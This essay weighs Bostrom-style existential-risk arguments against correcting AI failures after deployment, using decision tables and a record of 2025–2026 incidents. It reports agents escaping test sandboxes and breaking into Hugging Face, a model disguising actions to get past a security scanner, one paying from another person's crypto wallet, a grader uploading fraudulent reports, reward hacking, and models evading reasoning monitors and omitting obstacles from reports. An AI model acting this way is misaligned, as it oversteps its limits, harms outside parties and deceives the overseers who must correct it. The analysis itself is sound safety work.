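*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. It calls a risk endurable if people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or irreversibly cripples their lives. A stolen car is endurable for one person, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable for the whole world, and genocide is terminal for a people. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would either destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

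Bostrom argued that people learned to manage most dangers by trial and error. They had long experience of dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics, and the survivors of each disaster could do things differently. With an existential risk there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". He therefore called it unworkable to wait and see what happens, then limit the damage and learn from it. People would have to foresee new threats and accept the moral and economic sacrifices needed to prevent them. He thought they might find this difficult because nobody has ever witnessed such a disaster.

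Bostrom's first man-made example was the test of the atomic bomb in 1945. Some people had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted it as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. Physicists on the bomb project had a good enough theory to calculate beforehand that the atmosphere would not ignite. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for a system much more capable than any they have built.

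Bostrom's argument is almost true by definition. People can't recover from a disaster that permanently ends their ability to recover. But the argument applies equally to asteroids, engineered viruses and AI, and is not evidence that any of them will cause such a disaster. In the same paper, Bostrom listed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among possible causes of sudden extinction, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He ordered the list roughly from most to least probable, but meant the order mainly as a starting point for discussion.

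Expecting AI to cause such a disaster requires a separate argument. In a December 2025 article for Lawfare, Jakub Kraus wrote that this argument depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

The argument also leaves out the errors people might make on the way to a disaster. Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, accepts that Bostrom's categories draw useful attention to neglected dangers. But he worries that they encourage people to think of a catastrophe as a single event that either happens or doesn't, and to neglect the process that leads to it. A nuclear war, for instance, might follow years of arms-building, a political crisis and a false alarm. People can learn from the false alarm even if the war itself would leave nobody alive to learn from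 it.

If an AI disaster also developed in stages, people might correct the early ones without needing to recover from the last. This would require the early stages to resemble the last one closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that those lessons will carry over. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into two periods. In the first, called Before, AI isn't powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, called After, it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers can learn from their mistakes in the first period, but what they learn must work in the second without a trial, because a failed trial would kill the people running it.

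They compare this to considering a co-worker called Bob for dictator. You could first make him pretend dictator of your town, but the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up or refuse him the job. If he behaved well, you would learn little about what he would do with a real army.

A developer might try to improve the test by fooling a weaker AI into thinking it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI foolish enough to believe this would differ from one that really could take over. An AI that has only been told about a weapon also differs from one that has built it and understands how it works. To draw conclusions about the stronger AI, developers would need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as its abilities grow, and they could not fully test that theory until their lives depended on it.

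Their other example is Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but gives wrong answers near the speed of light. The signs of trouble were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. If everyone's survival had depended on a delivery to another star, scientists could have pointed to thousands of successful predictions, but a regulator would have had to refuse permission because of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

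The example shows that a theory can pass a great many tests and still fail under new conditions. But Newton's laws also worked for flying astronauts to the Moon, because a Moon rocket travels at a tiny fraction of the speed of light. Whether a theory keeps working depends on what has changed.

Space engineers sometimes have to get things right the first time. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes NASA's Mars Observer, a probe that cost $813 million. It launched in September 1992, and its operators lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was supposed to enter orbit. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could repair the probe, but the engineers were still alive and could use what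 they had learned to build the next one.

In a discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a critical essay on the book, one commenter accepted that Before and After differ but argued that the difference need not matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The commenter argued that the two periods might be similar in the relevant respects, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is too abstract to show that the risk of failure is high.

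Another commenter answered that something relevant clearly does change, because an AI that can confidently take over has a reason to try and a weaker one mostly doesn't. This is the reasoning behind the treacherous turn, and it doesn't apply to moving a machine to Australia, which gives the machine no new reason to misbehave.

A further comment on the non-review described how this could limit research. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale of ability, AI systems can reliably hide their aims from 40 upwards but cannot take over until they reach 80. Researchers could catch and study deceptive systems below 40, but their methods would have to work up to 80. Systems that get caught may also differ in important ways from those that don't.

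The essay itself, by an alignment researcher, argued that AI is improving continuously, so there will be "more than one chance to get it right". The researcher extended the story about Bob. Developers will build many Bobs, each more capable than the last, and people will give them real jobs. One Bob might work as an intern, a later one as a manager, and another as the actual mayor of a town. For the final Bob to surprise everyone, all the earlier ones would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expected people to see larger and larger failures along the way, and thought that if things ended badly, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

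In the comments, the author added that taking over would require several abilities, such as hacking and making biological weapons, which AI would probably develop at different times. According to the essay, people would meanwhile use AI to strengthen their own defences.

The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* isn't supposed to depend on sudden progress. Clara Collier argued in a review of the book that if progress is continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have discovered late. Engineers already have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they still have only one attempt. Similarly, research on weaker AI could be useful but not sufficient. People may learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they still won't have experience with one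 strong enough to succeed.

Collier and her critic were partly counting different things. Failures of weaker systems give people more chances to learn, but not more chances to survive a failure of the strongest system. How much people can learn from them depends on the kind of fault. If a model deletes files because it misunderstands its instructions, a correction that works on five successive models will probably work on the sixth. Five successes are much weaker evidence that a correction has fixed a fault that would appear only when a takeover was possible.

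Such a fault would stay hidden, though, only if weaker systems had aims they were willing to leave for a later system to achieve, and avoided revealing them. The non-review calls it unlikely that a model would identify with its successors in this way.

There may never be a single moment when everything depends on one AI system. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith linked a "first critical try" to the first point, if there is one, when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. One AI might have this advantage alone, or several might have it only if they cooperated. Humans could also lose power over a long period as many AI systems separately sought it, which would give people more time to notice and respond.

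Some researchers think no new model will gain a decisive advantage. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso has found alignment less difficult than he expected because developers can survive repeated failures and learn from them. He thinks powerful models need too much capital for one to gain such an advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. High costs make it harder for one company to get far ahead unnoticed, but they protect less against many copies of the same model acting together, or against a company giving its best model access to everything the company owns.

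Carlsmith still regards "generalization without room for mistakes" as the most fundamental problem in giving AI safe motives. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he describes it as making sure that an AI rejects catastrophically dangerous options even though nobody can safely test whether it would. When those options appear depends partly on what the AI controls, as well as on how clever it is. A system with no access to money, laboratories or other companies' computers has fewer ways to take over than an equally clever one that already runs them. People can therefore delay that point, and stay in the Before period for longer, by limiting what they let AIs control.

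Shu and Wei propose something similar. They would give AI systems no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources, and no power to expand their own permissions without outside approval. They offer a theorem that humans would then remain in control, but it assumes that these limits hold, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

### Deploy now or wait?

The British researcher David Collingridge described a more general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become part of everyday life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought that the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred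 roads. It could hardly have foreseen suburbs where people need a car, and once those suburbs were built, moving them was no longer a practical option for a government.

To deal with this dilemma, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and keeping them that way as they spread. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

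A simple calculation shows when it is worth waiting to learn more. Suppose a company can use a new AI system for two periods or wait until the second. In each period of use, the system earns 10 if it is safe and loses 30 if it is harmful. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, and its behaviour in the first period of use will reveal which kind it is. The expected value of one period of use, without knowing, is:

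0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If the company deploys the system now and can withdraw it later, it will use the system in the second period only when the system is safe. Deploying is then worth 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. If the company can't withdraw the system, it takes the same gamble in both periods, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4.

If the company waits, it earns nothing in the first period. If tests show in the meantime whether the system is safe, the company will deploy it only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the company learns nothing from the tests, it can only take the original gamble later, which is worth 2.

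| | Tests reveal the truth | Tests teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The company can withdraw the system | Deploy (10 against 8) | Deploy (10 against 2) |
| The company can't withdraw the system | Wait (8 against 4) | Deploy (4 against 2) |

Waiting is the better choice only when deployment is permanent and the company can learn about the system without deploying it. The tests don't have to be perfect. If they catch a harmful system with probability q and never reject a safe one, waiting is worth 2 + 6q, which is more than the 4 from permanent deployment when q is above one third.

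A small trial may be better still. If the company can try the system on a tenth of its customers, learn the truth and stop if necessary, the trial is worth 0.2 in the first period and 8 in the second, or 8.2 in all. But Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that a small trial can reveal how a superintelligent system would behave if it had a real opportunity to take over.

They would put such a system in the bottom right of the table, where nobody can withdraw a system after deployment or find out beforehand whether it is harmful. With the numbers above, the company should still deploy, but only because the average outcome is a gain. If a harmful system lost 50 per period instead of 30, each period of use would be worth −2 on average, and the company should never deploy unless it found a better test. In this part of the table, the decision depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, and Bostrom's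 argument does not establish either.

Withdrawing a system also doesn't undo the damage from the first period. If a harmful system caused a loss of 1,000 before the company could withdraw it, deploying would be worth −184, even with a working off switch.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this kind of reasoning in a 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether a government should develop a natural area when people will later learn more about the value of preserving it. The government can still develop the area later if it waits, but it can't undo the development. Arrow and Fisher showed that the government should therefore subtract the value of the lost option from the benefits of development, even if it doesn't mind taking risks. They called this value "quasi-option value". In the example, it is the 6 points that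 informative tests add to the value of waiting. A company that overlooked it would compare 4 points for deploying with 2 for waiting, and would deploy.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled a new technology, such as generative AI, that many industries can adopt. It raises productivity but might be misused, and society learns about the danger over time. They found that gradual adoption was best, usually slow at first and then faster. If the possible damage was large and grew in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement was a reason to adopt it more slowly.

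Acemoglu and Lensman also found that companies will adopt the technology inefficiently if they don't bear all the damage. Suppose the company in the example pays only 10 of each loss of 30, and other people pay the rest. Permanent deployment is then worth 12 to the company, and waiting for informative tests is still worth 8, so the company will deploy even though society would do better to wait.

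Joshua Gans reached a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) by changing the assumption about how people learn. If regulators discover harms only by watching AI in real use, delaying adoption postpones both the harms and their discovery. Gans found that this generally favours faster adoption, so that people can discover harms and respond to them sooner, and that the case is stronger if adoption is reversible. The top right of the table shows why. Deploying beats waiting there by 8 points, compared with only 2 when tests reveal the truth.

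Deploying a system can be worthwhile even when people expect it to do more harm than good at first. If the chance of harm in the example rises to 30%, the first period is worth −2. But the company learns whether to continue, and the second period is worth 7, so deploying and watching is worth 5 in total. If tests couldn't help, waiting would be worth 0.

Gans's argument is a good reason to release an AI system that marks homework, because teachers can notice its mistakes and go back to marking by hand. It is a much weaker reason to publish the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody could take the weights back, however much people learned from their publication.

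### Acting on limited evidence

Governments rarely know the probabilities in such a calculation. The International AI Safety Report, a research review by about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio, described their position in January 2025 as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared or find that it is too late to reduce the risk. The February 2026 edition repeated both warnings and noted that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

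Needless precaution does serious harm, as Wildavsky complained. Waiting is irreversible for patients who die while a government holds back an AI system that could have saved them, though the two-period example treats it as reversible.

Collingridge's dilemma can also apply to rules. A legislature may write them before anyone knows which dangers matter. By the time it finds out, companies may have spent so much on complying that they defend the rules as a barrier to new competitors. A government can reduce this problem by giving early rules an expiry date, so that they lapse unless somebody makes the case for renewing them.

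But a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been the right choice. In the example with permanent deployment and informative tests, the system is safe in four cases out of five, and waiting costs the company 10. In the remaining case, waiting avoids a loss of 60. The company therefore gains 4 on average by waiting, but someone who judged the policy by its usual result would abandon it, because the precaution usually turns out to be unnecessary.

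In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that governments can neglect whole classes of risk by demanding too much evidence before they act. It is fairly easy to count how often a model gives a wrong answer, but hard to measure whether people are losing influence over their institutions. Companies also control much of the information about their systems and have little reason to publish what might lead to regulation. A lack of public evidence may therefore mean that a system is safe or that nobody outside the company has been able to check.

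Casper and his colleagues call evidence irreplaceable, and they want the first regulations to produce more of it, for example by requiring developers to register their models, report incidents and allow independent assessments. Such rules cost much less than a ban, and a government can justify them without first proving that AI is dangerous. In the two-period example, these rules would raise q. If better access allowed outside testers to catch half of the harmful systems instead of none, the value of waiting would rise from 2 to 5, enough to make waiting better than an irreversible deployment.

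## How well have AI failures been corrected so far?

By the end of 2026, people could judge the see-and-respond strategy by real cases. AI companies had withdrawn faulty updates, paused training and shut down models, and some had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Some failures were in products that millions of people used. In others, AI agents (models that can act on their own, for example by running programs or visiting websites) broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing.

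### Faults in public products

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter people. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, the updated model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. Users complained within days. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model praised virtually any idea, and OpenAI announced on 29 April that it had restored an earlier version.

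The fault was easy to correct for the same reasons as in the online shop: anyone could see it, it had begun with a recent update, and OpenAI still had the old version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it trained on their feedback. It published a fuller account on 2 May, from which Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) concluded that developers should test for personality problems as they would for any other safety risk. OpenAI also acknowledged that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off before release, but that it had released the update because users in a trial liked it.

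Rolling GPT-4o back to the old version also restored that version's faults. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry post on LessWrong, blames the flattery on training with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It claims that even after the rollback, GPT-4o appears to have been a major driver of delusions and suicides. This is one critic's judgement, though it fits OpenAI's later admission about delusion and emotional dependency. Users had noticed the sudden change in the model's behaviour, but they had no such contrast to alert them to the milder flattery they were already used to.

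In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and would post the results publicly. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January it announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still sometimes obtained such images.

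This harm was easy to notice and to trace to Grok, and the company ran the software itself. Even so, its first measure left the feature available to paying users, and it took about two weeks to announce a general block, which could not retrieve the existing copies for the people in the photographs.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a correction that went better. The company had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods and had let a limited number of staff use it. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it also misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. It often kept looking for a way around a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

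In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The contest rules called for posting results on GitHub, a public website for software. The model spent an hour finding a way past the barrier meant to keep it offline, then followed the contest rules and posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. OpenAI could not take the method back, but the leak did no harm because it revealed only a clever way of training.

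In another case, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and wrote in its reasoning that this was to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result that nobody would approve.

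OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model tended to forget instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them. It also built a monitor that reviews everything the model has done in a session and can pause the session until a person has reviewed it.

OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model's commands had frozen, and it tried to stop every program on the machine that it had permission to stop, but the attempt timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

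OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss. But OpenAI found these faults by giving the model to a small, monitored group that it could cut off at any time, so the case supports cautious release much better than wide release. The replay was also a fairly easy test, because it used the kinds of failure that OpenAI had designed the safeguards to catch, and OpenAI did not publish how many the safeguards caught.

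Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, credited OpenAI for pausing and explaining why in detail. He objected that the model was still fundamentally misaligned if it would break restrictions whenever doing so helped it finish a task. A monitor can detect such an attempt, but the model may still try again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

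OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with some safeguards turned off so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. Agents escaped from the test environment and searched the internet for material about the test. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California later sued OpenAI, alleging that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an improvised message board and that nearly 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

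The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were also breaking into its internal systems. On 20 July, the two companies compared stolen login details and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that one of the models involved was more capable than any OpenAI had released.

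In August, OpenAI published a technical report that described several earlier warnings:

- In May, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using these messages, and also saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and decided that they did not need to stop it.
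- On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found, and let the tests resume on 7 July. By 9 July, agents had found another way out.

The attack on Hugging Face began 46 days after the May warning and 14 days after the June alarm, so OpenAI had time to respond. It had also noticed the activity, but its incident managers did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

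The repair in early July was a small attempt to correct an AI failure after it appeared, and it failed because it fixed the software store but did not change the agents. Axios reported that OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. Some training runs rewarded agents for completing the task even when they had exploited weaknesses in their environment. Fixing one weakness does little to stop an agent that has learned to look for others.

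Investigators also disagreed somewhat about what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face thought they were seeking material such as the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited that review to events between 7 and 13 July, so the outside experts did not investigate why staff had let the tests continue in June.

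Stopping the models took OpenAI more than a week, although they ran on its own computers. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every task using that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. Meanwhile, a different model had found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

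The damage to Hugging Face was limited. The agents ran programs on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to hacking tests. The lawsuit says repairs took the company's security team two weeks.

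OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A warning shot is an AI failure serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. OpenAI's response could not have kept the attack small, because the company didn't identify its agents until a week after the attack ended.

### Break-ins that took months to come to light

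On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after learning of it and 84 days after the agent opened the files.

Other companies disclosed break-ins involving their own AI after the Hugging Face attack became public. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during security tests, in incidents dating back to April (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Google confirmed in September that intrusions involving its AI had taken place in May.

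Anthropic meant its tests to be simulations but mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes how Opus 4.7, which was supposed to attack a fictional business, reached a real one with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that real systems installed. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had read a user's personal information. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so this breach may have been older than the other three.

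Correct settings would have prevented some of these failures, but models have also overstepped in tests run by others. In early August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

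Sometimes a company knew about a failure and did not disclose it publicly. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which people had edited only about 20 times in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* quoted the company as saying it was "past time" to decide when to report such incidents.

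OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports of misbehaviour. A month later, there were 19 reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most of the incidents had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. On 26 June, for instance, a model found the details of somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on the internet and made a payment from it. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether this was allowed, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

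Part of this delay reflects well on OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched millions of records of past training and testing with better methods for spotting misbehaviour, and so reported incidents that a company that never looked would have missed. But the search came too late to stop an agent that had finished its work in June.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 of these incidents. As IBTimes UK points out, this does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the state's claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had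 notified affected organisations and published a detailed report, and that every major AI laboratory had the same problem.

### Pauses in training

Besides repairing individual weaknesses, the companies paused some training and testing. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks, and kept a larger training run on hold until 28 August. In an interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

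On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had strengthened its security by then and detected the escape within minutes. But the run didn't stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

OpenAI noticed the problem much faster in September than in July. It needed only minutes to understand what its agents were doing, whereas it had needed weeks to understand their activity before the Hugging Face attack. Containment still failed, and the human decision was now the slowest step. An automatic stop could remove most of the two-hour delay, but false alarms would interrupt harmless runs.

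On 25 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models. According to Infobae, the state claims that this pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. Five days may be enough if the company already knows what to repair, but it is very little time to find out why a model keeps trying to escape.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company found the fault before any customer used the model, so for the public this was prevention.

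In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the accompanying safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI reported these results openly, but they are a bad sign for correcting future failures, because the company relies on such monitors to notice them.

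Smaller failures continued during the autumn. On 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected that the behaviour came from training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. If so, a safety measure had caused a new fault, as Uber's correction may have.

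OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. Inc. Russia reports that four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

### Two ways to read the record

The dates are clearest for seven of these cases:

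| Failure | Began | Who noticed, and when the developer knew | When others were told | What changed | Did a similar failure follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 25 April 2025 | Users; OpenAI knew within days | 29 April | Old version restored, new tests promised | Yes, in milder form |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | Users and the people pictured; xAI knew by early January | The images were public from the start | Limits on 9 and 14 January | Yes, testers still obtained images |
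| OpenAI's long-running model | First half of 2026 | OpenAI, during internal use | 20 July | Pause, new tests, monitoring | Not a serious one in that model by 20 July; other OpenAI models escaped |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Warnings from May, attack on 11 July | Hugging Face caught the attack; OpenAI traced it on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Models shut down, training paused, internet access restricted | Yes, on 20 September |
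| Medicare files | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI knew in August | 10 September | Internet access blocked in training and tests, wider monitoring | Yes, on 20 September |
| Anthropic's breaches | April 2026 or earlier | Anthropic, by July | The public on 30 July | Tests halted, some training paused | Anthropic found a fourth case in September, perhaps an older one |
| Escape during OpenAI training | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI, within minutes | By 25 September | Broader pause | Smaller failures in October and November |

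Supporters of see-and-respond can point out that people found and responded to every one of these failures, and that society could withstand the damage from the break-ins. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, argues that the July attack exposed weaknesses before criminals could widely use similar methods. Hugging Face's defences also worked before anyone knew where the attack had come from, the sort of resilience Wildavsky recommended.

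Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have made a similar argument about society as a whole. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, they compare AI safeguards to the better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safe enough for widespread use.

Critics can cite the same table. Users, Hugging Face and independent researchers all found failures that the developers had missed, underestimated or kept quiet about. People whose systems or data were involved sometimes waited months to be told. Most importantly, similar failures recurred after nearly every correction, sometimes within weeks.

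Failures can recur even when correction is working, as long as they become rarer, as they did with LeCun's jet engines. To show the same for AI agents, a company would have to publish how often they misbehave per thousand hours of work, before and after each correction. Counts of incidents are a poor substitute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. If people were using agents twice as much by August, each agent had become safer, but if use hadn't grown, either agents had become slightly more dangerous or people had become better at reporting incidents.

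The stronger objection to the favourable reading is that the damage stayed small for reasons that had little to do with the developers' corrections. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test. If they had been trying to destroy data, they would have had more than two days to do it, and OpenAI would still have been a week from knowing that the agents were its own. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. His prediction is untested, and he runs a competing company. But even a swarm much less capable than the one he describes could do more damage than the one in July if it took as long to identify.

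The record therefore supports correcting AI failures after they appear when the faults are visible and occur in products that a company runs itself, if the company wants to fix them. For agents that break rules to finish a task, the record shows that companies can learn to notice misbehaviour much faster, but it does not yet show that they can stop it.

### Failures that nobody found

The table leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so it makes correction look better than it is, though nobody knows by how much. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were still working through a huge number of possible cases. Many of these may turn out to be trivial.

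Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and one of their methods could help. Suppose a company searches its records and finds 40 incidents. Outside researchers search separately and find 10, of which 5 are also on the company's list. The company found half of the outsiders' incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which would make the total about 80:

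estimated total = (company's finds × outsiders' finds) ÷ finds in common = (40 × 10) ÷ 5 = 80

Together, the two searches found 45 different incidents, so about 35 would remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every incident is equally easy to find. If some are hard for everyone to find, the true total is higher than the estimate. An agent that hid its actions from both searches would not appear on either list, which is a serious weakness if the greatest danger comes from AI systems that conceal what they do.

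Missing a failure during training may also make a model more likely to repeat it, whereas missing one in ordinary use only loses the company a chance to learn from it. Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, explained that when a scoring program doesn't detect that an agent has cheated, it rewards the agent as if it had succeeded, which makes the agent more likely to cheat again. When an OpenAI model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission, the automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct.

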